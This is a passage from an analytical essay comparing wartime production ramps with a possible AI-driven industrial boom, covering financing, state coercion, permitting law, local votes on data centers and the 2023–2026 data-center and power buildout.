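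The company is taking a considerable risk. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, a full year's revenue would fall slightly short of its commitments for the next twelve months, even if it had no other expenses.

### Can profit replace urgency?

If robots were profitable enough, investors would build them quickly even without a war. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that does the work of someone earning $30 an hour. It would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night. He expects capital "would flood in".

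The robot would do about $22,000 worth of work a month, so it would be worth paying almost three-quarters more to get it a month sooner. Robot makers could then offer suppliers several times the usual price for gears and motors, which would help pay for night shifts and rushed construction. Wartime governments used large orders and generous contracts to similar effect.

But the six-week figure depends on several favorable assumptions. It leaves out the cost of electricity, repairs and the other equipment a robot needs. A robot that worked at half a person's speed for 40 hours a week would take 50 weeks to earn $30,000. It would take more than three years to earn today's price of about $100,000, and by then it might have worn out.

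Competition would also shrink the profits. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot labor would cost 8% of the human wage. If its price fell to that level, the robot would bring in only $2.40 an hour. Recouping its purchase price would take 17 months, and a month's delay would cost less than $2,000. So the financial urgency would be greatest at the start of a boom, when robots are scarce, and would weaken as they became common. Speed probably matters most at the start too, since early shortages of parts and machine tools would hold everything else back.

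Profit is a weaker incentive for starting a ramp than for accelerating one, because robots that cannot yet do useful work do not pay for themselves. The Manhattan Project began before anyone knew how to make a bomb. Because its managers were unsure which fuel they could produce in time, they built plants for both enriched uranium and plutonium. The project cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million. Few private investors would have kept paying, but in 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the project what the Congressional Research Service describes as essentially a "blank check".

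### What happens when returns disappoint

Investors can stop funding a project when it loses money, while a government fighting for survival has little choice but to keep spending. In World War II, American military spending stayed at 42% of GDP for two years, although most of it went to things that would never generate revenue.

The AI companies have less room to keep spending than their budgets suggest. Free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, came to $62 billion for the four large companies over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Three of them had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. If the four increase their investment from about $730 billion to $1 trillion in 2027, they will need roughly $210 billion more from customers, lenders or shareholders to avoid running short.

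Despite shrinking cash flow, the companies have so far raised their spending forecasts for 2026, from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity". Companies may reasonably accept poor returns for several years if they fear that a competitor will take the whole market. Competition between companies can therefore partly substitute for war in driving spending, but only while somebody is willing to finance it.

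Contracts make it harder to stop spending suddenly. In September 2026, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* carried a Reuters report that an earlier version of Anthropic's plans rested largely on deals it could not cancel. The November total is somewhat more flexible, since Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the part with conditions or termination rights at $213.8 billion, or 24%. But a bankrupt customer can't pay, even under a binding contract. Existing contracts also don't guarantee new orders, and a ramp needs each year's orders to be much larger than the last.

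Governments also lose interest when they are not at war. President Jimmy Carter called the 1970s energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", yet federal spending on energy technology peaked at 0.1% of GDP and fell steadily in the 1980s as oil became cheaper. Apollo's funding peaked in 1966, three years before the first moon landing. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the government itself was the customer for the atomic bomb and the moon rocket, while new energy technology had to sell in an ordinary market. This difference matters for robots because a government that wanted a robot industry at any price might have to buy the robots itself.

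### Would rivalry keep the money coming?

Binder expects countries and companies with automated factories to reinvest most of their output, because anyone who consumed more of it would soon fall behind. An automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon without needing defense workers. He calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output, a share he considers conservative, would double every 20 months.

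*AI 2027* describes a similar scenario. In the ending where the race continues, AI systems in Washington and Beijing each warn that the other side is developing terrifying weapons. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in special economic zones, where very high pay attracts workers who have lost their jobs. The zones produce consumer goods and weapons, but most of their new manufacturing capacity goes into building more capacity. Earlier in the scenario, China, which is three months behind in AI, offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, but the president agrees with the leading AI company that the United States should not stop while it is winning.

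In this scenario, private investors provide most of the money in pursuit of profit, and the government waives the rules because it fears China. This seems more plausible than a wartime budget, since the government would not have to raise taxes to 1940s levels to get the factories built.

Rivalry could also reduce reinvestment. American private investment collapsed during World War II while military spending soared. A country that expected war within a year would want its factories to make drones and shells, which can't build more factories, while one that expected a confrontation in ten years would do better to expand its factories first. An arms race therefore supports the fast-growth forecasts only if both sides think they have time to expand before a conflict.

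There were some signs of restraint in late 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". These talks are already quite different from *AI 2027*, in which the president refuses to negotiate, but guardrails on AI need not restrict factories or robots.

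OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on November 30. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

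Such limits would weaken some forecasts of industrial growth much more than others. The fivefold speedup in *AI 2027* relies on superintelligent managers, which the limits might delay or prevent. Binder's calculation assumes only AI that can do what people do, so an industrial race could continue under a cap set above human ability. The limits could reduce spending indirectly, because companies are building data centers partly in the hope of much better models. So far, the talks and the proposal are statements of intent, and the large companies have not cut their spending plans in response to either.

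### How much time would the extra money save?

Wartime levels of saving would speed up an industrial explosion less than one might expect. The table shows how many years electricity and other utilities take to reach two and four times today's output in Binder's 71-industry model, under different saving rates and construction lags. All cases assume that factories run around the clock.

| Share of output reinvested | Doubled, half-year lag | Doubled, one-year lag | Quadrupled, half-year lag |
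|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.3 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| 70% | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

Raising the saving rate from 30% to 70% brings the first doubling forward by only 1.0 to 1.2 years, and nearly all of that gain comes from the first 20 percentage points. Above 70%, more saving makes almost no difference, because growth is then limited by how quickly the economy can make machinery and put up buildings. Spending less on haircuts or restaurant meals cannot produce more machine tools this year. Even postponing purchases of cars and other durable goods, as Americans had to during the war, has a negligible effect in the model, because these goods make up less than 2% of consumption.

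In this model, a government that wanted a fast boom would gain more from finishing plants sooner than from persuading people to save as much as they did in 1943. At 70% reinvestment, cutting construction time from a year to six months brings the first doubling forward by 1.6 years.

High saving matters more later, when the economy has the machinery industry it needs to turn extra savings into factories. With a half-year lag, the second doubling takes 3.2 years at 30% reinvestment and 1.9 years at 70%.

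A high reinvestment rate would also be much less painful than in wartime. If people kept consuming what they do today while output grew, reinvestment would pass 60% of output by the second year and approach 90% by the fourth. Nobody would have to consume less, but people would not get richer as the economy grew rapidly, and they would probably demand a share of the growth well before the fourth year.

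The United States currently puts about 18% of its GDP into private investment. Adding the share of GDP that the military spent in 1941, 11%, would bring the total close to 30%. Adding the 1943 share, 42%, would bring it to 60%. On Binder's figures, spending like a country fighting for its life, as in 1943, rather than one that fears a war, as in 1941, would therefore shorten the first doubling of electricity by about a year. This assumes that all the extra money goes into productive capital, which was far from true in the actual war.

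### What money cannot reproduce

Rich companies can place large advance orders like those that persuaded wartime suppliers to expand. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, and a supplier with a share of those orders has good reason to build a new plant. Rich companies can also pay people to move and work nights, or build two versions of a factory in case one fails.

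But companies can't always get what they need by spending more. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in providing capacity. When several companies want the same scarce equipment, higher offers mostly affect who gets it first, at least until suppliers can expand. A wartime government could ban less urgent uses, but no company has the legal power to do that.

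A government can also promise to absorb losses that would ruin a business. Suppose a reducer maker needs two years to build a plant and five more to earn back the cost. A six-week payback for its customers does little to reduce its risk if the boom might end in three years. The supplier could ask for payment in advance, but then the robot maker takes the risk, and its own investors may lose patience before the investment pays off.

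Money also cannot buy the public consent that came with the war. American legislators funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was, and the Secretary of War discouraged those who asked. The public accepted rationing and longer hours because it believed in the cause. A company that wants to build a power plant for its robots can offer the neighbors jobs and compensation, but it would struggle to convince them that the country's survival depends on the plant.

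## How much did past ramps depend on state coercion, and what legal friction remains?

In 1942, neither the neighbors of an American war plant nor the car companies whose workers and machines it needed had much say. If compulsion produced most of the wartime speed, wartime multipliers are a poor guide to what companies could do on their own in peacetime.

### What wartime governments could order

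US car makers are the clearest example of state coercion. They built nearly 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941, slightly more than in 1940, although the military already wanted their workers and machine tools. The government stopped sales of new cars on January 1, 1942, and production ended in February. In 1943, the industry made 139 cars. No company had wanted to convert first and lose customers to its rivals, and an order that applied to all of them removed that risk.

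| Power | How it worked | Delay it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Halt of civilian car production | Applied to every manufacturer from February 1942 | Waiting for companies to free workers, tools and floor space |
| Compulsory orders and priorities | From September 1940, officials could make a company accept a military order and fill it first, and could seize a plant that refused | Refusals, and waiting behind civilian customers |
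| Contracts without competitive bidding | Allowed across the war agencies from December 1941 | Months of bids and negotiation |
| Government-financed plants | The Defense Plant Corporation, founded in 1940, paid for factories and leased them to companies | Raising private money, and doubts about what a plant would be worth after the war |
| Price and wage controls | Ceilings on most prices and wages from 1942 | Suppliers holding out for more money, and workers leaving for better pay |

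Price and wage controls probably did the least for speed. They also made it harder for short-staffed plants, such as Boeing's in Seattle, to attract workers. The threat of seizure was real, but the government used it mostly to end labor disputes, not to punish companies that refused to make weapons.

Soviet coercion went much further. In the second half of 1941, officials dismantled about 1,500 industrial plants in the path of the German army and sent them east by rail. Quitting a job without permission had been a crime since 1940, and from December 1941 a worker who left a defense plant could face five to eight years in a labor camp. Managers did not have to negotiate for sites or compete for staff. Tank output rose from about 6,600 in 1941 to more than 24,000 in 1942, then stayed flat in 1943. Some of the 1942 increase came from engineers who made the tanks simpler to build.

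### Orders or profits?

Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) gives business most of the credit for American production. It follows the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser and William Knudsen, who left the presidency of General Motors in 1940 to help run defense production. In Herman's account, the government placed large orders, let companies earn a profit and write off new plants quickly, and mostly left them to work out how to produce.

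Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) stresses state direction. The government paid for roughly two-thirds of new wartime industrial plant and owned many of the largest factories that private companies ran. Officials supervised contracts closely and took back profits they considered excessive. Wilson argues that business leaders later ran a publicity campaign that played down the state's role.

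Both accounts can be right, because a government can fund production without coercing companies. Companies that ran government-built factories for a fee usually did so out of self-interest. The synthetic rubber industry grew faster than any other wartime case in Denain and Rivière's table, and it depended far more on government plants than on forced conversion.

The fighter records also suggest that compulsion was not essential to the early growth. Output grew 2.6-fold in 1941, while car factories were still making cars, and 2.4-fold in 1942. The absolute increase was much larger in 1942, about 6,100 aircraft compared with 2,700, and required more of the workers and suppliers released by the halt in car production. Stricter control also did not always bring faster growth. Britain could direct civilians into particular jobs, a power Congress never gave Roosevelt, yet British aircraft output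 grew more slowly than American output after 1941.

Artillery shell production is evidence that compulsion speeds up ramps. Western governments wanted shells urgently after Russia invaded Ukraine, but they relied mainly on ordinary contracts, and output grew only 1.7-fold a year. The orders were also far smaller than those of 1942, so it's hard to tell how much compulsion would have added.

Military contracts and public money probably explain most of the American growth, and compulsion explains how quickly the car plants became available. The government had to force car makers to convert in 1941 because they had a safe business and military work was risky. A robot boom might need less compulsion, because car makers would want to convert if robots paid for themselves within months.

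### What a president could order now

The Defense Production Act of 1950 preserves part of the wartime system. The president can make companies accept orders and fill them before other customers' orders, and can allocate scarce materials. The government can also offer loans and purchase commitments, or let competitors coordinate without breaking antitrust law. The Act originally included powers to control wages and prices and to requisition property, but Congress let them lapse in 1953.

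For AI and its supporting industries, presidents have mostly used the Act to collect information or provide money. In 2023, President Biden used it to require developers of the largest AI models to report on their training and safety tests, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Biden also used the Act to support American production of circuit boards and advanced chip packaging.

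In 2026, most activity under the Act has been in energy. Congress had set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Act, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists some of the spending: up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, $42 million for a gas pipeline that New York officials oppose, and up to $50 million for a two-year project to add 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) reports up to $150 million more for oil refineries. A presidential finding also named transformers and transmission lines as essential to national defense, which makes them eligible for the money.

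These sums are small, given that the four largest investors in AI infrastructure spend $1 billion about every ten hours. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a wartime law that has become a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. That description fits the energy projects, and such subsidies are far from directing industry as the government did in 1942. Even for munitions, the administration chose voluntary agreements with manufacturers in June, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026).

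A president could go further and give power equipment for AI data centers or robot factories priority over other orders. This would move those customers up the queue without shortening it, and if too many projects got top priority, the ratings would become meaningless, as they did before the Controlled Materials Plan. Emergency powers can also work against AI companies. In October 2026, a federal order meant to prevent blackouts allowed a power distributor to move large customers onto backup supplies, as Combs reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026).

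### Reviews, grid queues and local votes

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they approve. In 2020, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that a full environmental impact statement had taken an average of four and a half years and a median of three and a half. Only a small share of projects need a full statement, but that share includes many of the large power lines, pipelines and mines that a fast-growing economy would need.

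Connecting to the grid can take just as long. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power plant finished in 2023 began operating nearly five years after its owner applied for a connection, up from under two years for plants finished in 2008. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, said in 2024 that large data centers could also wait up to seven years to be connected. Some of these delays are legal or administrative, but others come from building substations and lines.

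Congress has tried to shorten the federal part. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It cuts the deadline for suing over an environmental review from six years to 150 days and allows only people who commented on the project to sue, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Courts can send a flawed review back for correction but can no longer halt a project because of it.

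Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that Jason Grumet, the head of a clean-energy trade group, expects that permits for a major project could now take two or three years instead of six to eight. If construction takes another two years, the total would fall from about nine years to four and a half. That would double the speed, about as much as the most favorable case for better planning of a single plant. But this estimate is a supporter's guess, and agencies have until June 2027 to put the law into their procedures. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee's bill that could make it harder to stop* (2026), John Ruple, a law professor at the University of Utah, says the law treats symptoms without an understanding of their cause. Critics also point to staff shortages at the agencies, which the law does not fix.

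The law applies only to projects that involve a federal permit, federal land or federal money. A factory on private land may involve none of these. It would benefit mainly if its power line or gas supply arrived sooner, and its building permit would still depend on local officials and voters.

Local voters have become a serious obstacle for data centers. On November 3, 2026, they favored limiting development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeating 13 that supported them (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026). The approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In the other contest, in Harwood, North Dakota, voters rejected an extra review requirement. Voters had also favored limits in all six earlier contests.

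Electricity bills were a major concern, along with land use and pollution (Betz 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*; Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

These results overstate national opposition, because measures reach the ballot where people already object. Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding. The United States has more than 19,000 municipalities, so a developer can usually look elsewhere, though it may lose a year of preparation and a good grid connection. Zoning delays are hard to average because a local vote tends to end a project at one site rather than delay it.

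Most of the measures would not affect a robot factory, but some could. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres, needs more than 20 megawatts of power, or needs more than half a million gallons of water a day. Under Denain and Rivière's estimate, each humanoid plant would have about 126 acres of floor space.

### Why does a Western factory take two years?

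Denain and Rivière's figure of six to nine months for a new Chinese factory is a best case. Ten to twelve months is more usual in China, and most Western countries take two years or more. The main example of a fast build is Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took eight months.

Tesla's other plants help show how much of the gap comes from the law. Tesla began building in Texas in July 2020 and started making cars there about 17 months later. Texas is among the easier American states to build in, and its officials wanted the plant, yet the plant took twice as long as the one in Shanghai. In Germany, Tesla started work in early 2020 and was making test cars by late 2021, but it could not sell any until the state of Brandenburg gave final environmental approval in March 2022. That last approval therefore delayed Tesla by a few months at most, out of about two years.

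This comparison suggests that suppliers, skills and construction practice account for at least half of the gap. If a plant takes 8 months in Shanghai, 17 in Texas and 24 in Germany, then 9 of the extra 16 months in Germany would have causes other than strict European rules. The split is rough because the Texas plant was much larger, both Western projects went through the pandemic, and Texas has some permit rules of its own.

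Conversions of existing plants are more encouraging for the West. American companies can refit a car plant in six to ten months, about as long as a new plant takes in China. A refit needs few new permits, but it also needs no foundations or roof, so we can't tell how much of the time saved comes from avoiding legal delay and how much from avoiding construction. Refits show that American engineers can install a production line quickly when the building and power supply are ready.

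Chinese manufacturers also benefit from nearby suppliers, an advantage that no legal reform would reproduce. Parts makers, assemblers and customers often share an industrial district, so a manufacturer there can test a redesigned part much sooner than one that has to wait for a shipment from Japan.

### Could a special economic zone waive the delays?

A special economic zone is an area where a government relaxes its usual rules or taxes to attract industry. In *AI 2027*, such zones let superintelligent AI build robot factories without the usual bureaucratic procedures. China creates a separate zone for AI research at a large nuclear plant, so the data center there doesn't have to wait for electricity.

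Shenzhen, a zone that China opened to foreign investment in 1980, grew by more than 20% a year for four decades, by official figures, doubling about every four years. It was also next to Hong Kong and could draw millions of workers from the rest of China. Most zones have grown more slowly. A 2017 World Bank study, which used satellite images of lights at night to estimate growth, found that zones on average grew no faster than the countries they were in. Tesla's Shanghai plant owes little to zone rules, because the area became part of the city's free-trade zone in August 2019, when the plant was nearly finished.

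The United States could legally create such a zone. In 2005, Congress let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any law that would delay barriers on the Mexican border, and secretaries have since waived dozens of statutes, including the one requiring environmental review. But much of the border land in Texas is private, and acquiring it still delayed construction for years.

Federal land would avoid some of this trouble, since local zoning has much less force there. The Energy Department is already opening some of its land to data centers (Lyons-Burt, 2026, *How DOE Is Tackling the Data Center Power Crunch*). In a zone on such land, a factory could get approval in a day. It would still need precision reducers, copper and probably a power line, and most of those would come from places where the ordinary rules apply. A single zone might therefore work well for the first few million robots,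 but to double the whole economy, a government would have to relax the rules for mines, refineries and transmission lines almost everywhere.

### Would authoritarian states build faster?

In a podcast episode, Forethought's Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Such states can clear land, override local objections and tell state banks what to finance.

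Even a modest advantage in construction time would compound. In the earlier growth formula, g = a × e^(−gL), suppose capital produces its own value in new capital each year, so a is 1. If builders commit materials gradually, an eight-month project ties them up for four months on average, and a two-year project for twelve. An economy with eight-month projects would double every 10.8 months, and one with two-year projects every 14.7 months. If the two started at the same size and were otherwise alike, the faster one would be 2.8 times as large after five years.

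It is hard to tell whether China's speed comes from authoritarian government, since a dense network of suppliers and long practice at building factories would help under any political system. The wartime record also shows no clear link between authoritarian government and speed. American aircraft output grew almost as fast as Japan's between 1941 and 1944, and faster than Germany's. The democracies also adopted emergency powers during the war, and a modern democracy that felt equally threatened could presumably do the same.

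Governments with wide discretion can obstruct industrial projects as well as build them. The Trump administration has used regulatory powers to block wind projects, and the new permitting law limits how agencies can withhold permits, according to the Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026). An authoritarian ruler who distrusted AI, or feared what unemployed workers might do, could stop a robot industry more easily than any American president could.

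One reader of the podcast page raised a different problem. An AI planner might work out how to make a chair with the fewest resources, but without prices it might be unable to learn what people want and what work they will accept at a given wage. This would matter little if a government only wanted more factories and weapons, but much more once the factories were supposed to make consumer goods.

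The advantage is therefore probably real but narrower than it first appears. It is largest for projects that need a lot of land and anger many neighbors, such as dams, power lines and nuclear plants. At the signing of the permitting law, Trump said China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years, while the United States had opened one. The difference should be much smaller for a robot factory inside an existing industrial area.

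### AI can speed up paperwork, but not consent

AI could remove much of the administrative delay. It could draft an environmental review, compare it with thousands of earlier ones and answer public comments as they arrive. It would also relieve the staff shortages that critics of the new law complain about. If officials accepted its work, a review that now takes years might take weeks, most of them spent on field surveys and the comment period.

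Opponents would have the same tools. Under the new law, only people who commented on a project can sue over its review, so anyone with doubts has a reason to comment early. AI could write a detailed objection to every project in a county at almost no cost, and agencies might then need AI to keep up with the objections.

Preparing documents faster would not have changed the November vote results, because voters were not objecting to slow paperwork. People need time to hear about a project, argue over it and vote. A company can avoid some of this delay by choosing sites where few people would object, and AI could help find them.

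It can also offer the neighbors more. The new law does some of this by requiring large data centers to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades they need. Its Democratic sponsor's office estimated that they would contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under the old policy (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). Congress may already be weakening this requirement, since the Senate has passed a follow-up bill that would exempt some data centers. The environmental law group Earthjustice says in an analysis that the exemption might cover AI services, according to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026), a post on a climate advocacy site.

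Payments work best when people object to what a project costs them. A robot factory that earned back its investment in a year or two could afford to cut its neighbors' electricity bills and still build quickly. It would be harder to compensate people who objected to the robots themselves because they expected to lose their jobs to them.

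## Did the data-center and power buildout of 2023–2026 exceed historical rates?

The AI construction boom is evidence of how money and competition affect a production ramp, but it is weak evidence about the effect of AI direction. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few very rich companies competed for the same chips and electricity, each afraid of falling behind. People managed the projects and did the physical work, with only partial help from AI, and no government forced companies to convert factories. If the boom matched wartime growth, companies can reach such rates without a war. Where it fell short, AI planners might have done better, but we can't tell from this case by how much.

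### Growth year by year

Researchers count AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip with Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is weak, and any slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

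The table gives the annual multiplier for four other measures of the buildout. Nvidia's annual reports show data-center revenue rising from $15 billion to $47.5 billion, $115 billion and then $194 billion in the year that ended in January 2026. The real-estate firm CBRE tracks the power capacity of leased data centers in the main American markets. The Census Bureau measures spending on data-center buildings, excluding servers. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) counts new power plants.

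| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI computing capacity sold, worldwide | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia's data-center revenue | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Power capacity of leased US data centers | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| US spending on data-center buildings | no figure | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| US generating capacity added | no figure | 1.2 | 1.1 |

(The 2.5 is an average since 2024. The Census figures, and CBRE's for 2025, cover the twelve months to June.)

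AI chips therefore grew about as fast as American fighter output during World War II, which multiplied by 2.2 to 2.8 a year. Data-center buildings grew more slowly than Western artillery shell production did after Russia invaded Ukraine. Amazon, the largest cloud company, said in October 2025 that its data centers had twice as much power as in 2022 and would double it again by 2027. That is growth of 26% a year from 2022 to 2025 and 41% a year from 2025 to 2027. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that electricity use by the world's data centers had grown only about 12% a year since 2017.

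Computing capacity can grow much faster than buildings because chips keep improving. One of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. Part of the growth in computing capacity therefore comes from better chip design rather than higher production. Power use is closer to a physical measure of size, as weight was for aircraft. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled each year.

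### Correcting for the small start

The installed stock of AI chips grew faster than annual sales over the whole period, but it started small. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth in the latest year was 2.6-fold.

The early records are also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has data from 2022 for Nvidia, from 2023 for Google and from 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. When a company is first included, chips it was already selling can look like growth. The wartime fighter table that began in July 1940 has a similar problem.

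Starting in 2024 avoids most of the base effect, since Nvidia's data-center business already had annual revenue of $47.5 billion. The fair wartime comparison is then fighter output from 1942, which grew 1.9-fold a year. Computing capacity grew faster, at 2.5-fold a year, and Nvidia's revenue grew at about the same rate as fighter output, doubling on average in each of the next two years. So the base effect explains the sixfold growth of 2023, but the growth since then is comparable to wartime growth.

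The chip industry as a whole grew far more slowly. The Semiconductor Industry Association reports that worldwide chip sales rose 19% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Some of the 2025 increase came from higher memory prices. Wartime fighter production also outpaced the rest of American industry. In both cases, the favored product grew quickly partly because it took capacity from other products.

### Fewer phones instead of fewer cars

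AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The memory maker Micron has said that a gigabyte of it takes about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. At that ratio, a factory that switches wafers to high-bandwidth memory makes about three fewer gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte it adds for AI.

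The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14% that year, then fall further in 2027. It expects cheap phones to be hit hardest, with shipments of phones priced under $200 falling from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

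The wartime government banned car production, but AI companies drew memory away from cheap phones without a ban, by paying more for it. Phone makers then raised prices or dropped models. This is good evidence that a rich industry can take scarce capacity from consumers without legal power over suppliers. But the diversion has been milder than in wartime, and it was easy in one respect, because the same companies make memory for both AI and phones. A robot maker would also need gears, which it could not get by outbidding phone makers for wafers.

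### Colossus: 946 megawatts in under 16 months

The fastest large project of the boom was Colossus, the first big data center built by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. xAI installed 100,000 processors in a disused appliance factory in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. By February 2025, the site had the computing power of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

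Using an old factory saved xAI the time needed to construct a building, but the site did not have enough electricity. The local utility could offer only about 50 megawatts at first, roughly a third of what 100,000 such processors need. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the region's power, did not approve 150 megawatts until November 2024. In the meantime, xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and used large batteries to smooth the load.

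County officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without an air-pollution permit. In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, published aerial photographs showing 35 of them. The county granted a permit for 15 that July, about a year after the first arrived. Colossus therefore avoided the waits for a grid connection and a permit that would have delayed an ordinary project. Its neighbors, many of whom already lived with heavy industrial pollution, had little say until the turbines were running.

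The successor is much larger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* tracks its construction using satellite images, company filings and a count of the cooling equipment. The power figures cover only computing equipment.

| Date | Stage | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing begins beside an existing building | 0 | 0 |
| October 2025 | First group of chips running | 239 MW | 278,000 |
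| April 2026 | Second group running | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | Third group running | 946 MW | 1.1 million |
| February 2027 | Third building finished (projected) | 1,531 MW | 1.8 million |

This time xAI put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, which Epoch AI thinks may have been a way to get faster approval. *xAI's Colossus 2* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) called the company's plan a "genius trick" for beating rivals to market. It expected xAI's data-center capacity for a single cluster, counted as buildings and power ready for chips, to pass Anthropic's and Meta's by the third quarter of that year, but warned that the chips would come later. By Epoch AI's count of working chips, Colossus 2 did not take the lead until the summer of 2026.

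Few other companies could have done the same. xAI's speed came partly from renting trailer-mounted turbines that had already been made for other uses, and the stock would soon have run out if everyone had wanted them. A data center is also easier to finish quickly than a factory. It can work at full capacity once the last servers are running, while workers at Willow Run still had to learn how to make bombers after the plant was built.

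Other sites were nearly as fast. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Epoch AI's records suggest that waiting for power explains some of that range. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, where the local utility is building three gas plants, first appears in those records in December 2024, and Epoch AI expected it to have no working chips two years later.

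The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Its power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Both are wartime rates. But the record for one site can rise just because a company puts more of its chips in one place. In late 2025, the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held only about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Companies' plans also imply slower growth in computing capacity, since the largest site in January 2028 would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which is growth of about 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2.

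### The shortage kept moving

In 2023 the scarcest part of an AI chip was its advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its stacks of memory on a shared base. The Taiwanese company TSMC did nearly all of Nvidia's. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company could meet about 80% of demand and expected the shortage to last 18 months. TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025. A supplier that wanted to expand could therefore grow almost as fast as wartime aircraft production, and chip shortages soon stopped being the main complaint.

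The next problem was finding sites with enough power for the chips. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips sitting in inventory for lack of powered buildings. Utilities were quoting waits of years for a large grid connection. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that the average wait for a transformer, which steps voltage up or down between the grid and a site, had risen from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. The largest transformers could take four years.

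Companies that tried to avoid the grid by generating their own power had to wait for gas turbines. By the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of three companies that dominate the market for large turbines, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts. It expected to make about 20 gigawatts a year by the middle of 2026, so a new customer could expect to wait roughly four years. Some companies instead bought smaller engines, fuel cells or old aircraft engines converted to make electricity.

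Then memory ran short, and the constraint was back in the chip factories.

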